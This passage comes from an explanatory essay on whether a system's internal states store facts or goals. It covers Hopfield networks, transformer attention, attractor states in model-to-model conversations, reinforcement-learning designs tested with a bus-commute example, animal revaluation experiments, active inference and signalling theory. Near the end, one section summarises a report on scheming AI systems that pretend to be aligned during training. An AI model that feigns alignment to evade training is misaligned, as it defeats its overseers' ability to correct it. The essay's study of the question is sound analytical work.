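Here is one run, starting with every unit at +1.

| Unit updated | Its total | State afterwards | Energy | Requirements broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | (+1, +1, +1, +1) | 2 | 4 |
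| 2 | −1 | (+1, −1, +1, +1) | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | +1 | (+1, −1, +1, +1) | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | −3 | (+1, −1, +1, −1) | −6 | 0 |

Further updates change nothing. We can say that the network has recalled its pattern from a cue with two errors or that it has solved a small problem about a square, and both descriptions fit every step.

If unit 1 had been updated first, the network would have ended in the reverse state, (−1, +1, −1, +1). That state is a correct solution because it meets all six requirements, but it is a memory error because nobody stored that pattern. The two descriptions therefore imply the same behavior but differ on whether the network succeeded.

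### What could tell the two apart

One could distinguish a stored pattern from a stored objective by where the weights came from. They record a pattern if someone showed the network a checkerboard and applied the Hebb rule, and they encode an objective if an engineer wrote down six requirements. This difference is real, but it doesn't affect how the network will behave from now on. It is also harder to apply to modern networks, because a log of training adjustments would contain no labels separating facts from goals.

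The network's connections to the world are more informative. Suppose the four units correspond to four tiles on a table, each black on one side and white on the other, all showing white. In one machine, a camera sets the units' starting values and a screen displays the state they settle into. The screen shows a checkerboard, which misdescribes the tiles. In another machine, each unit controls a motor that can turn its tile over, and the machine turns two tiles to make a checkerboard. The two machines have the same weights but differ in direction of fit, just as the thermostat's direction of fit changed when a motor on the dial replaced its furnace.

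Changing the problem can also help distinguish a memory from an objective. If someone rearranges the tiles, a memory needs new weights to stay accurate, whereas an objective can keep its weights while the motors put the tiles back. The way the weights change can also help. Storing a pattern in which tile 4 has the opposite colour means reversing all three of unit 4's weights. If an engineer instead decides that tiles 1 and 4 should match, only the weight between them changes, and the best available state is still the old checkerboard or its reverse, with one requirement broken. Storing a single pattern could never produce that set of weights, so they would be some evidence of an objective, though storing several patterns at once could also produce them.

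### A network that memorises its own attractors

A memory and an objective can also occupy the same weights at the same time. In 2009, Watson, Buckley and Mills, in *The Effect of Hebbian Learning on Optimisation in Hopfield Networks*, proposed a method that later papers call the self-optimisation model:

1. Set the weights to encode a problem. Call these weights W₀.
2. Start the network in a random state and let it settle.
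3. Apply the Hebb rule to the state it has reached, adding αsᵢsⱼ to each weight, where α is a small learning rate.
4. Return to step 2 with the new weights, and repeat many times.

The working weights are then W₀ + W_L, where W_L is the accumulated memory of the states the network has settled into. The experimenters always score those states with the original W₀, because W₀ encodes the problem they want to solve.

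Low-energy valleys tend to have large basins, so the network settles into good solutions more often than bad ones and stores them more strongly. Mediocre solutions also tend to get some pairs of units right. Because the Hebb rule stores pairs, the correct pairs from different solutions reinforce each other and can add up to a better solution that the network has never visited. The method works because of these combinations, which would be unwanted spurious patterns in an ordinary memory.

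Watson and colleagues illustrate this with 100 units in a ring, where nearby units have the strongest connections and every pair should match. Without learning, the network settles into many short stretches of matching units. With learning, the stretches grow over 5,000 runs until the whole ring matches. At double the learning rate, the network still converges on a single state, but it is a worse one, with two stretches instead of one.

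Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese tested 72 learning rates, each with 2,000 random seeds, on a problem with 100 units in 20 tightly connected groups. When the rate was very low, the network kept settling in many different states. When it was very high, the network converged before finding a good solution. At the best rate, the network had a 65 per cent chance of ending with a lower energy than 99.9 per cent of the states reached without learning. In *Scaling up the self-optimization model*, Weber, Koch and Froese (2022) found similar behaviour in a much larger network of 10,000 units.

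Stored goals are hard to tell from stored facts here because the computer needs only the sum W₀ + W_L. W_L starts as a record of the states the network has visited, but it pushes later runs towards those states in the same way as the original requirements do. In the four-unit network, one round of learning at α = 1 would double every weight. An observer could describe the result as a stronger objective, as the old objective plus a memory of having met it, or as two copies of the memory. The experimenters can separate the parts only because they kept a copy of W₀.

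### Liars, a checkerboard and a map

Weber, Koch and colleagues (2023) apply the method to concrete problems in *On the use of associative memory in Hopfield networks*. They write each requirement as a logical clause, give each broken clause a penalty, and read the weights off the total penalty, much as we did for the square.

In the liars problem, every person either always lies or always tells the truth. For example, Alice says that Dan is a liar, Dan says that Bob tells the truth, and Cal says that Bob is a liar. Dan and Bob must therefore be of the same kind, and Alice and Cal must both be of the other kind. Either Alice and Cal are the truth-tellers or Bob and Dan are. Weber and colleagues gave the network 50 people and 34 statements. After 1,000 runs with learning, it settled in a state that broke no clause. But they had to tune the learning rate to the random seed, because the statements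 had no regular structure for the network to use.

Colouring a checkerboard of 64 tiles was much easier, although it needed 128 units, one for each combination of tile and colour. Forty runs with learning were enough, at a learning rate more than ten orders of magnitude lower. At higher rates, the network converged early on a wrong colouring and could not escape it.

The last problem had no perfect solution. The researchers took a map of 16 countries, mostly in South America, and asked for a colouring in which neighbours differ. The map needs four colours, but they allowed only two, so the result depended on how heavily they penalised each kind of failure. With equal penalties, the network left three countries without a proper colour. When they penalised leaving a country uncoloured or giving it two colours five times as heavily, every country got one colour, but more neighbours shared a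 colour. In a third version, they weighted each border by its length.

In that third version, Costa Rica ended up the same colour as Panama. Changing Costa Rica's colour would have lowered the original energy without creating a conflict at any other border. But the network had learned too quickly, and its working weights now kept that colour from changing. Weber and colleagues say that the constraint was broken "forever". When they repeated the experiment with a learning rate about a third as high, the problem disappeared.

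We can describe the faulty network as still having the original objective, with a misleading memory that prevents it from finding a better colouring, or as having acquired a new objective, which it satisfies. The network has failed if we score its map with W₀, but succeeded if we score it with the working weights. The second description seems more accurate, because the requirement that Costa Rica and Panama differ no longer affects where the network settles. On this view, the requirement is still the researchers' goal but no longer the network's. The first description is natural for the researchers because they know what they asked for, but an observer without W₀ would have no reason to suspect that the network had ever had this requirement.

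### Attention as a memory lookup

Later researchers greatly increased the capacity of Hopfield networks. The classical energy can be written as a sum, over the stored patterns, of the square of each pattern's overlap with the current state. In a dense associative memory, a higher power replaces the square, so the closest pattern counts for much more than the rest. In a network of N neurons, capacity grows in proportion to Nⁿ⁻¹ with the nth power and reaches about 2 to the power N/2 with an exponential.

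Ramsauer and colleagues extended the exponential version to states that can take any numerical value. If the columns of a matrix X are the stored patterns and ξ is the current state, one update is

ξ′ = X softmax(β Xᵀξ)

Here Xᵀξ measures how well the state matches each pattern. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the new state is the weighted average of the patterns. The constant β controls how strongly the best match dominates. Suppose the patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the state is (0.8, 0.2). With β = 10, one update gives about (0.998, 0.002), which is nearly perfect recall of the first pattern. With β = 1, it gives about (0.65, 0.35), and repeated updates converge to (0.5, 0.5), the average of the two patterns.

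This formula is almost the same as the attention operation in transformers, the networks behind current language models. At each position in a text, a transformer computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. Attention compares the query at one position with the keys at others and returns a weighted average of the values:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The query corresponds to the current state and the keys to the stored patterns. β is 1/√d, where d is the length of a key. Another matrix then converts the retrieved patterns into values. Ramsauer and colleagues found that the attention units in a transformer's early layers mostly average over everything, while those in higher layers average over smaller groups of patterns. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) adds that attention corresponds to a limiting case of a more general Hopfield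 network, in which some variables adjust so fast that we can treat them as settled.

A Hopfield update lowers an energy, but this does not show that transformers pursue goals. Recalling a letter from a smudged copy also lowers an energy, so by that standard every act of memory would count as pursuing a goal. The transformer as a whole also has no single energy that it reduces. The keys depend on the current text, so the energy landscape changes with every input. Each layer performs one update and passes the result to another layer with different weights, without repeating the update until the state settles.

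The equivalence explains how a transformer can fetch information from its context. Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "The red door is locked" and "Go through the red door". Attention could retrieve information about the door from both sentences using the same formula. To find out whether the model treats that information as a description or a target, we would have to follow what later layers do with it.

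### Recurring end states in model conversations

Since 2025, people have also used "attractor" on a much larger scale, for the way conversations between language models tend to end. Anthropic reported that when two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talked freely, they drifted towards a "spiritual bliss" state. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that over 90 per cent of such conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and very few words.

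In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven models each talk to a copy of itself for 60 messages. Four models, from four different companies, reached the bliss state in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The researchers suggest that the state comes from the dynamics of dialogue rather than from the characteristics of a particular model. The three exceptions make this hard to accept as a full explanation, especially since one of them is a Claude model.

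Other models' conversations end differently. A forum post from the MATS research programme, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, describes 30-turn conversations that began with open invitations such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." GPT-5.2 kept designing systems and procedures. When the prompt was about climbing, two copies began by discussing climbing styles and offering training advice, and ended by repeating the same short lines about gym grades to each other.

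Ko and Geiping studied such tendencies more systematically. They had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and converted each message into a list of numbers that captures its meaning and style. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final messages fell into a region distinct from those of the other models. This also happened when the researchers assigned no sides, and repeating some debates with new random seeds produced similar regions. When different models debated, they usually ended closer together. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual region, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way.

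These regions are distinct from the models' opinions. Ko and Geiping asked the models for their views after every turn and found that copies of the same model did not consistently push each other to extremes. Grok's messages could come to resemble its opponent's while their positions stayed apart. The models converge at least partly on a manner of talking, such as a habit of flattering the other speaker or commenting on the conversation.

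One proposed explanation for the bliss state doesn't involve a goal. Each copy of the model may reply with a slightly stronger version of whatever tendency it finds in the other's message. If each reply were 10 per cent warmer than the last, the conversation would be about 17 times as warm after 30 replies. The ending would be predictable even though nothing in either copy represented it or selected replies to reach it.

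The MATS post also reports results from different stages of training for OLMo, a model whose developers publish intermediate versions. At one stage, every conversation became an exact loop, often of polite phrases such as thanks or offers of help. After further training, the conversations became more varied, and later still, in four out of five runs, they turned into short meditative messages. The loops are a clear case of convergence without a plausible goal, since it is hard to see what a model would be trying to achieve by thanking its copy ten times in the same words.

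A better sign of a goal would be that a system reaches the same end after someone blocks its usual route. In an experiment close to this, described in the MATS post, the experimenter forbade GPT-5.2 to design frameworks, number its versions, or use several other features of its usual ending. The conversation started normally, but by turn 22 it contained a branching scheme for making decisions. A habit of making each reply slightly more systematic than the last would produce the same apparent persistence. To find evidence of a goal, an experimenter would have to set up a conversation in which the model's usual way of replying led away from the end state, and see whether the model changed its replies to get there.

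## Where different kinds of agent keep their objective

A Hopfield network encodes any facts and goals it has in a single energy function. Engineers who build a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error from a reward signal, can choose how far to separate the two. A small task is enough to show the effect of that choice.

Every morning, an agent takes either a red bus to North station or a blue bus to South station, then catches a train. The train goes to the beach on 80 per cent of days from North and 20 per cent of days from South, and to the museum on the rest. The beach gives a reward of 1 and the museum gives nothing, so the agent should take the red bus.

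Now suppose one of two things changes. In the reward change, the museum gives a reward of 1 and the beach gives nothing. In the transition change, the rewards stay the same but the stations swap timetables, so the train from North reaches the beach on only 20 per cent of days. After either change, the red bus is worth 0.2 on average and the blue bus 0.8. Someone carries the agent to the beach and the museum to collect the new rewards, or to the two stations to ride the trains, so it learns about the change without taking a bus. The test is which bus it takes the next morning.

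### Cached values

The simplest design, Q-learning, stores one number for each action in each situation. This number, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and chooses well from then on. After each step, the agent adjusts it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in its new situation s′. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, but we can set it to 1 for such a short trip. The learning rate α sets the size of each adjustment. Suppose α is 0.1, the red bus has a value of 0.5, and boarding the train at North already has a value of 0.8. Arriving at North raises the value of the red bus to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.53, and further trips bring it close to 0.8.

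A value of 0.8 could come from an 80 per cent chance of a reward of 1 or a 40 per cent chance of a reward of 2. The agent's other values may not show which. If the beach gave a reward of 2, and the trains reached it on 40 per cent of days from North and 10 per cent from South, every stored value would be the same. An observer who watches an agent bet on the rain faces a similar ambiguity, but that agent may hold its probabilities and values separately. A Q-learner stores only their product, so inspecting it cannot resolve the ambiguity.

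The objective is outside the agent, in the reward signal. After the reward change, the agent collects nothing at the beach, but the red bus keeps its value of 0.8 because the agent has not taken it again. The transition change lowers the value of boarding the train at North to 0.2 but also leaves the red bus at 0.8. The next trip on the red bus would lower its value only to 0.74. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* points out that methods that learn without a model of the environment have to relearn when its dynamics change.

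### Successor features

A second design stores what is likely to follow an action separately from how much each result is worth. Peter Dayan introduced the idea in 1993, and Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version that can carry learning over from one reward function to another. The value of an action is

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

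The list ψ(s, a) gives the expected future amount of each feature, such as visits to the beach or the museum, and w gives the reward for each feature. For the red bus, ψ is (0.8, 0.2), so with w = (1, 0) its value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

The same separation works for whole environments. If r lists the reward in each state and T holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the values of the states are

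V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = Mr

The matrix M records how much time the agent can expect to spend in each state, giving less weight to later visits. *Reward Bases* notes that an agent that has stored M can recompute its values immediately after any change in the reward r.

In the bus task, the reward change replaces w with (0, 1). The red bus's value falls to 0.2, the blue bus's rises to 0.8, and the agent takes the blue bus the next morning. The transition change is harder because riding the trains corrects what the agent expects from each station but leaves its list for the red bus at home at (0.8, 0.2), so it still takes the red bus.

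The stored predictions also depend on how the agent used to behave. Suppose South station has a café that the agent tried early on and then ignored because it gave no reward. If the café starts giving a reward of 5, the agent should take the blue bus. But ψ for the blue bus contains no café visits, because the agent had stopped going there, so the new reward is multiplied by zero. M and ψ therefore partly record the agent's old objective, as well as describing the world.

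### A separate model and reward function

A model-based agent stores each step of the journey (the red bus leads to North, and North leads to the beach on 80 per cent of days) and, separately, the reward at each place. It works out the value of a bus only when it has to choose. A new reward or a new timetable therefore affects its next choice, but each choice takes more calculation.

| Design | Where the objective is | Red bus after the reward change | Red bus after the transition change |
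|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | In the reward signal, outside the agent | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Successor features | In the reward weights w | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Model-based | In the reward function | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The correct value is 0.2 in both columns, so only the model-based agent always chooses the right bus.

In most agents with a stored reward function, that function is also a prediction. The agent learns that the beach gives a reward of 1 by going there, and corrects the number if the reward turns out to be lower. In that respect, the number is a fact about the beach. It works as part of a goal because another part of the program selects the action with the highest predicted reward. If the program selected the lowest instead, the agent would use the same numbers to avoid the beach.

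### Goals that arrive as inputs

A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input and outputs an action suited to both the goal and the situation. Our agent takes the red bus when the goal is "beach" and the blue bus when it is "museum". If its training covered both goals, changing the input is enough to send it to the museum instead of the beach. After the transition change, however, it still takes the red bus when the goal is "beach", because its weights contain a rule for choosing buses that suits the old timetable.

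*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can recover the timetable from such a policy if the agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals. A goal may be a sequence of up to n steps, such as visiting the beach and then the museum, or a choice between sequences. The agent counts as competent if its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

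The method sets goals that the agent can meet in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose the agent will make ten train journeys from North. It must first press a button to commit itself to reaching the beach either more than k times or at most k times. If k is 7, an agent that knows the timetable should choose "more than 7", which has a 68 per cent chance of success. If k is 8, it should choose "at most 8", which has a 62 per cent chance. Switching between 7 and 8 shows that the agent treats the chance of reaching the beach on each journey as about 0.8.

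For a transition with true probability P, Richens and colleagues show that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.19 for goals of 11 steps and 0.06 for goals of 101 steps. They also prove that no procedure can recover useful probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes, because such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is.

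Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues derive a model from a policy and a goal. This avoids the identifiability problem only if the agent pursues the goals it is given. An agent that always tried to reach the beach would press "more than k" every time, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it thinks the train always goes there.

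*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) later extended the result to agents that cannot see everything or that act partly at random. Agents are also better at some goals than others, and *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows how competence at goals that isolate one transition implies knowledge of that transition. An agent could therefore know the timetable at North accurately and the one at South poorly.

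*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the meaning of "world model" remains ambiguous, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model. The theorem shows only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the timetable. It does not show that the network consults a timetable or could correct one after a visit to North.

### Revaluation tests in animals and people

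The two changes to the bus task have counterparts in animal psychology. The reward change resembles outcome devaluation, the method that put rats off their food pellets. The transition change resembles contingency degradation, in which experimenters leave the reward alone but weaken the link between the reward and the action. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* uses the standard measure of this link:

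ΔP = P(outcome given the action) − P(outcome given no action)

Suppose a rat gets a pellet half the times it presses a lever and never otherwise, so ΔP is 0.5. If the experimenters also start giving it free pellets half the times it does not press, ΔP falls to 0. The rat may like pellets as much as ever, but pressing no longer makes it more likely to get one.

Some devaluation experiments use two actions. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a design in which an animal learns to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution, then gets as much as it wants of one of these before the test. The second action helps to rule out a general loss of appetite or energy, which should reduce both actions rather than only the one that earned the devalued reward. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed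 behaviors in the rat* used both devaluation and degradation on the same rats, since an action traditionally counts as goal-directed only if it depends on both the current value of the outcome and the causal link to it.

*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* points out that goal-directed action can break down in three places: knowledge of what the action causes, the value of the outcome, or the way the two combine. The study of obsessive-compulsive disorder illustrates the third. After contingency degradation, what people with the disorder did no longer matched what they knew about the effects of their actions. Better information would not necessarily help in such a case.

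Contingency degradation is a weaker test of an agent's design than it seems, because the animal can practise under the new conditions while the free pellets arrive. A Q-learner's value for not pressing would rise, so it would eventually press less without representing any causal link between pressing and pellets. The bus task prevents this kind of practice because the agent learns the new timetable without taking a bus.

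Experiments with people use the same precaution. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task in which participants first see two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the second and third stimuli of each sequence. In reward revaluation, the two rewards are swapped. In transition revaluation, the third stimuli are swapped but keep their old rewards. Finally, participants choose between the two starting stimuli, which they have not seen since the first phase. A learner with only cached values should miss both changes, and a model-based learner should notice both.

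In two behavioural studies published in 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to reward revaluation than to transition revaluation. We would expect this pattern from successor features. But people still adjusted somewhat to transition revaluation, so they may combine stored predictions of this kind with some step-by-step planning.

A learner with a complete model can also seem better at reward revaluation if it learns about rewards faster than transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* tested 130 low-risk drinkers on a multi-stage task and compared several simulated learners, each over 1,000 runs. One was model-based, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions, so after one new experience it would have moved 90 per cent of the way to the new reward but only 30 per cent of the way to the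 new transition. The study also used policy revaluation, in which a path that participants had learned to avoid becomes the best one, as the blue bus does when the café starts to give a reward.

A revaluation test can show that an agent stores an outcome's value separately from the habit of pursuing it, but it reveals less about how the agent stores everything else. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues that choices that look model-based can come from successor predictions, which the agent learns through much the same updates as cached values. A rat that passes a devaluation test may therefore know where its actions lead without knowing the steps in between.

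### Preferences written as probabilities

The designs so far use different kinds of number for facts and objectives, such as a probability for a train's destination and a reward for the beach. Active inference, a neuroscience theory also used to build artificial agents, represents both as probabilities. An agent has a generative model that predicts what it will observe, and its preferred outcomes are those it gives a high prior probability. In *Hierarchical Active Inference*, the value of an outcome is the logarithm of this probability.

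One common version scores each plan partly by its risk, which measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones:

risk = Σ predicted × ln(predicted / preferred)

Suppose our agent's preference distribution gives the beach 0.9 and the museum 0.1. The red bus has a risk of 0.04 and the blue bus 1.36, so the agent takes the red bus. In general, the agent also favours plans that reduce its uncertainty, but we can ignore this if it always sees clearly where it is.

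An agent with preferences written this way may reject an option that always leads to the outcome it prefers most. A new bus that always led to the beach would have a risk of 0.11, which is higher than the red bus's. The agent would rather take the red bus and go to the museum one day in five, because this is closer to the distribution it prefers. If we raise the preference for the beach to 0.99, the new bus has a risk of only 0.01 and the red bus 0.43, so the agent takes the new bus. According to *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), the choices a designer has to make include how strong a preference is and whether the goal changes over time.

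A related method, control as inference, also treats choosing an action as an inference problem, but it adds a separate variable for whether each step is optimal. Reward determines the probability that a step is optimal. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* that this keeps the agent's model of the world separate from its goals. In active inference, the goals bias the model itself toward predicting that the agent will get what it wants.

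### Whether active inference erases desire

Some proponents of active inference have concluded that we do not need desires to explain behaviour. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects to press it and expects not to be hungry. When a prediction does not match the world, the brain can revise the prediction, as in perception, or act until the prediction comes true. The philosopher Andy Clark defends a version of this in *Agency, choice, and the predictive mind*, where a single construct plays the roles of both belief and desire.

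Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that one state cannot be both a belief and a desire. Someone who reaches for a mug has to represent both that their hand is by their side and that they want it on the mug. If a single prediction does both jobs, the brain must predict that the hand is already on the mug and ignore the evidence that it is not. The theory allows this by giving the prediction a high "precision", or weight. But more weight on the prediction means less on the senses. In reality, people watch their hands as they reach and correct the movement if something disturbs it.

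Yon and colleagues also point to cases where what people expect differs from what drives them. People with a drug addiction may expect no pleasure from the drug and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. These cases are hard to describe with only one kind of state.

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, reply by distinguishing two uses of the theory. Models of motor control, such as the reaching example, may have no term for desire. Models of decisions do contain terms for what the agent desires and how strongly, though under different names. The paper's simulations of an agent in a dark room illustrate this. If the agent only wanted its predictions to come true, it could stay there and predict darkness. The simulated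 agent leaves, and it can do so for different reasons, such as to gain information or a reward.

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, make a similar distinction and give a clearer test. In what they call the optimistic version of the theory, an agent acts because it stubbornly predicts good outcomes, and the objections about desire apply. In the preference version, matrix A stores what the agent expects to observe in each state, matrix B stores how its actions change the state, and a separate matrix C stores its preferred outcomes. If an agent that prefers red explores a world that is entirely blue, it comes to believe that the world is blue but still prefers red.

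This agent would pass both of our tests, because changing the reward affects only C and changing the transitions affects only B. The C matrix contains probabilities, but they do not describe the world, just as a thermostat's setting is a temperature but not a reading.

Keeping desires in a separate matrix is not enough if the same evidence changes both beliefs and desires. Junker and colleagues discuss a 2021 model by Noor Sajid and colleagues in which an agent learns to prefer whatever it observes most often. In one simulation, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek obstacles. If our agent learned this way, a few weeks of trains to the museum would make it want to go to the museum. Junker and colleagues argue that beliefs and desires must follow different update rules, so that an agent can expect one thing and still want another.

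The objection of Yon and colleagues is therefore strong against theories with one kind of prediction, but much weaker against the preference version. They acknowledge that models with separate predictions about the world and about actions could restore the distinction. But the preference version then cannot be said to explain all behaviour with a single kind of state.

### Descriptions that depend on the goal

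All these designs assume that an agent can describe its situation before evaluating it. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) proposes that description and evaluation arise together from a goal. The paper draws on the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we group different things under one concept, such as "cup", because they serve the same purpose.

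In their theory, a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Distributions that rank equally form a single "telic" (from the Greek word for an end or purpose) state. Suppose six routes lead from home to the park. For someone who only wants to reach the park, all six belong to one state. If the person also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café form one state and the other routes form a second. The goal therefore determines which differences between experiences the agent represents.

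An agent's representation may leave out details that don't matter to its goal. An agent that cared only about reaching the beach might have no reason to distinguish two routes that were equally likely to get there, even if only one passed through North station. A researcher who found that the agent ignored the station would have learned something about its goal.

The account still needs separate facts, however. The agent has to predict what it will observe after each action to know which distributions of experience it can bring about. Amir and colleagues give it a fixed model of the environment and set aside how it learns one. If the timetable changed, that model would be wrong whatever the agent wanted. Their proposal concerns how an agent sorts possible experiences once it can predict them. They also predict that brain areas usually associated with either states or values encode the two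 jointly, but they call such predictions speculative.

### What gradient descent might produce

In all these examples, a designer decided where to store the objective. Large neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which adjusts their weights step by step, and nobody specifies that a reward function should be stored in one place and a map in another.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might pretend to be aligned during training, contrasts "clean" and "messy" goal-directedness. A clean system has a goal slot and a separate engine for pursuing whatever is in the slot. A messy system's apparent goals come from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations activate, so it is hard to say which parts are goals, beliefs or skills. The model-based agent in the bus task is a clean system. Carlsmith thinks humans fall somewhere in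 between. People can work out how to do unfamiliar tasks, but they also sometimes take a cookie they did not want until they walked past the jar.

The difference affects how training could change a goal. In a clean system, gradient descent might only have to change the contents of the slot, and the engine would immediately work toward the new goal. In a messy one, it might have to change habits, tastes and patterns of attention throughout the network. Carlsmith gives the example of two workers on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work itself. Bob is just as able as Fred and is trying to do well, but his compassion affects how he sees and acts as well as what he wants. He is likely to be worse at the job because he handles the animals less roughly and is distracted by disgust.

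Carlsmith thinks training on very varied tasks should favour explicit reasoning about how to reach a goal, while training for speed on a narrow range of tasks should favour local rules. For example, a bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons through every trade, but those instincts could fail with cryptocurrencies. He expects even quite advanced AI systems to remain messy to some extent, but considers how messy an open question.

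The bus task suggests why a high training score cannot show where an agent keeps its objective. As long as the rewards and the timetable stay the same, the Q-learner, the successor-feature agent and the model-based agent all take the red bus and earn the same reward, so that score would not lead gradient descent to favor any of the three designs. If the rewards changed often during training, a network that stored them separately would have an advantage, and if the timetables changed too, so would one that could update a map. A network trained under varied rewards but fixed timetables might therefore store its goal fairly separately but be unable to correct its facts easily. To find out what a particular network has learned, researchers have to change its circumstances or examine its internals.

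## What makes an internal state describe or direct

Philosophers have proposed two kinds of criteria for deciding whether an internal state stores a fact or a goal. Information criteria concern what the state correlates with. For example, the height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature, so it carries information about the temperature. Use criteria concern what the state brings about, as a thermostat's setting brings about a temperature. Researchers test for information with probes and for use by editing activations.

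Most states in a working system meet both criteria to some extent, and some simple signals meet both fully.

### Signals that describe and direct at once

Millikan defines a thing's proper function as the use that explains why the thing still exists. The blink reflex usually goes off without keeping anything out of the eye, but animals still have it because it occasionally does. A representation is directive if its function is to guide whatever uses it into bringing about what it represents. It is descriptive if what it represents has to be true for the user's normal response to succeed. For example, your belief that there is an umbrella in the closet can help you stay dry only if there is one.

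A hen's food call both describes and directs. Its function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it means something like "come here and eat". It works only if there is food, so it also means "there is food here". Millikan assumes that a chick runs in direct response to the call, without first forming a belief about food, consulting its desire to eat, and drawing a conclusion. She calls such signals "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

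The honeybee's dance is another example, since it indicates both where the nectar is and where to fly. There is evidence that the dance makes a watching bee mark the nectar on an inner map. Millikan would still count the mark as a pushmi-pullyu if the bee used it only to fly there and collect the nectar. A researcher who finds a map inside a network should therefore also ask how many ways the network uses it.

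An animal benefits from storing pure descriptions and pure directions separately only if it can also combine them by inference, because facts and goals are useless without each other. It can then keep a fact it has no use for yet, or a goal it does not yet know how to reach. Millikan therefore expects that beliefs and desires evolved later than the simpler signals. The designs in the bus task differ in a similar way. A Q-learner's value for the red bus resembles the hen's call, because it reflects how past trips turned out and directly determines a choice. The model-based agent can use the same timetable to reach either the beach or the museum.

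Millikan suspects that people still use some pushmi-pullyu representations. If you intend to be in Paris on Friday, that intention makes you book a train and also lets you predict that you will miss a dinner at home. Storing the plan and the prediction separately would waste space in the brain.

### Who has to decide

The philosopher David Lewis described a simple signalling game in 1969. A sender sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Both players succeed if the act suits the state. When the players coordinate perfectly, each signal goes with one state and one act, so nothing in the game determines whether a signal means "the world is in state 1" or "do act 1".

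Lewis suggested classifying signals by who has to deliberate. A signal is indicative, like a statement, if the receiver has to work out what to do, and imperative, like a command, if the sender has already worked that out. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, extends this to animals by counting as deliberation any process that takes in information and produces something like a decision. When vervet monkeys hear the snake alarm, they stand on two legs and look around before deciding what to do, so the call seems indicative. When they hear the leopard alarm, they usually run up a tree at once, so that call seems imperative.

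California ground squirrels usually give one alarm for predators in the air and another for predators on the ground. But they sometimes give the "air" alarm for a ground predator that is already close, and the "ground" alarm for a bird that is still far away. Huttegger suggests that the "air" alarm is a command for emergencies and the "ground" alarm is a report for when there is time to think.

In Huttegger's mathematical model, the players score only if the receiver chooses the right act and the right player deliberates. The sender should deliberate in one state and the receiver in the other. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, reports two objections. Michael Franke pointed out that linguists do not identify imperatives by checking whether anyone deliberated, though this matters less for animal calls. Kevin Zollman objected that once the players coordinate perfectly, every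 signal reveals both the state and the act. An indicative should reveal only the state, and an imperative only the act.

### Measuring the difference in bits

We can turn Zollman's idea into a measurement. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The information that a signal M carries about an act A is

I(M; A) = H(A) − H(A given M)

Here H is uncertainty in bits, −Σ p log₂ p, so the formula compares how uncertain the act is before and after we see the signal.

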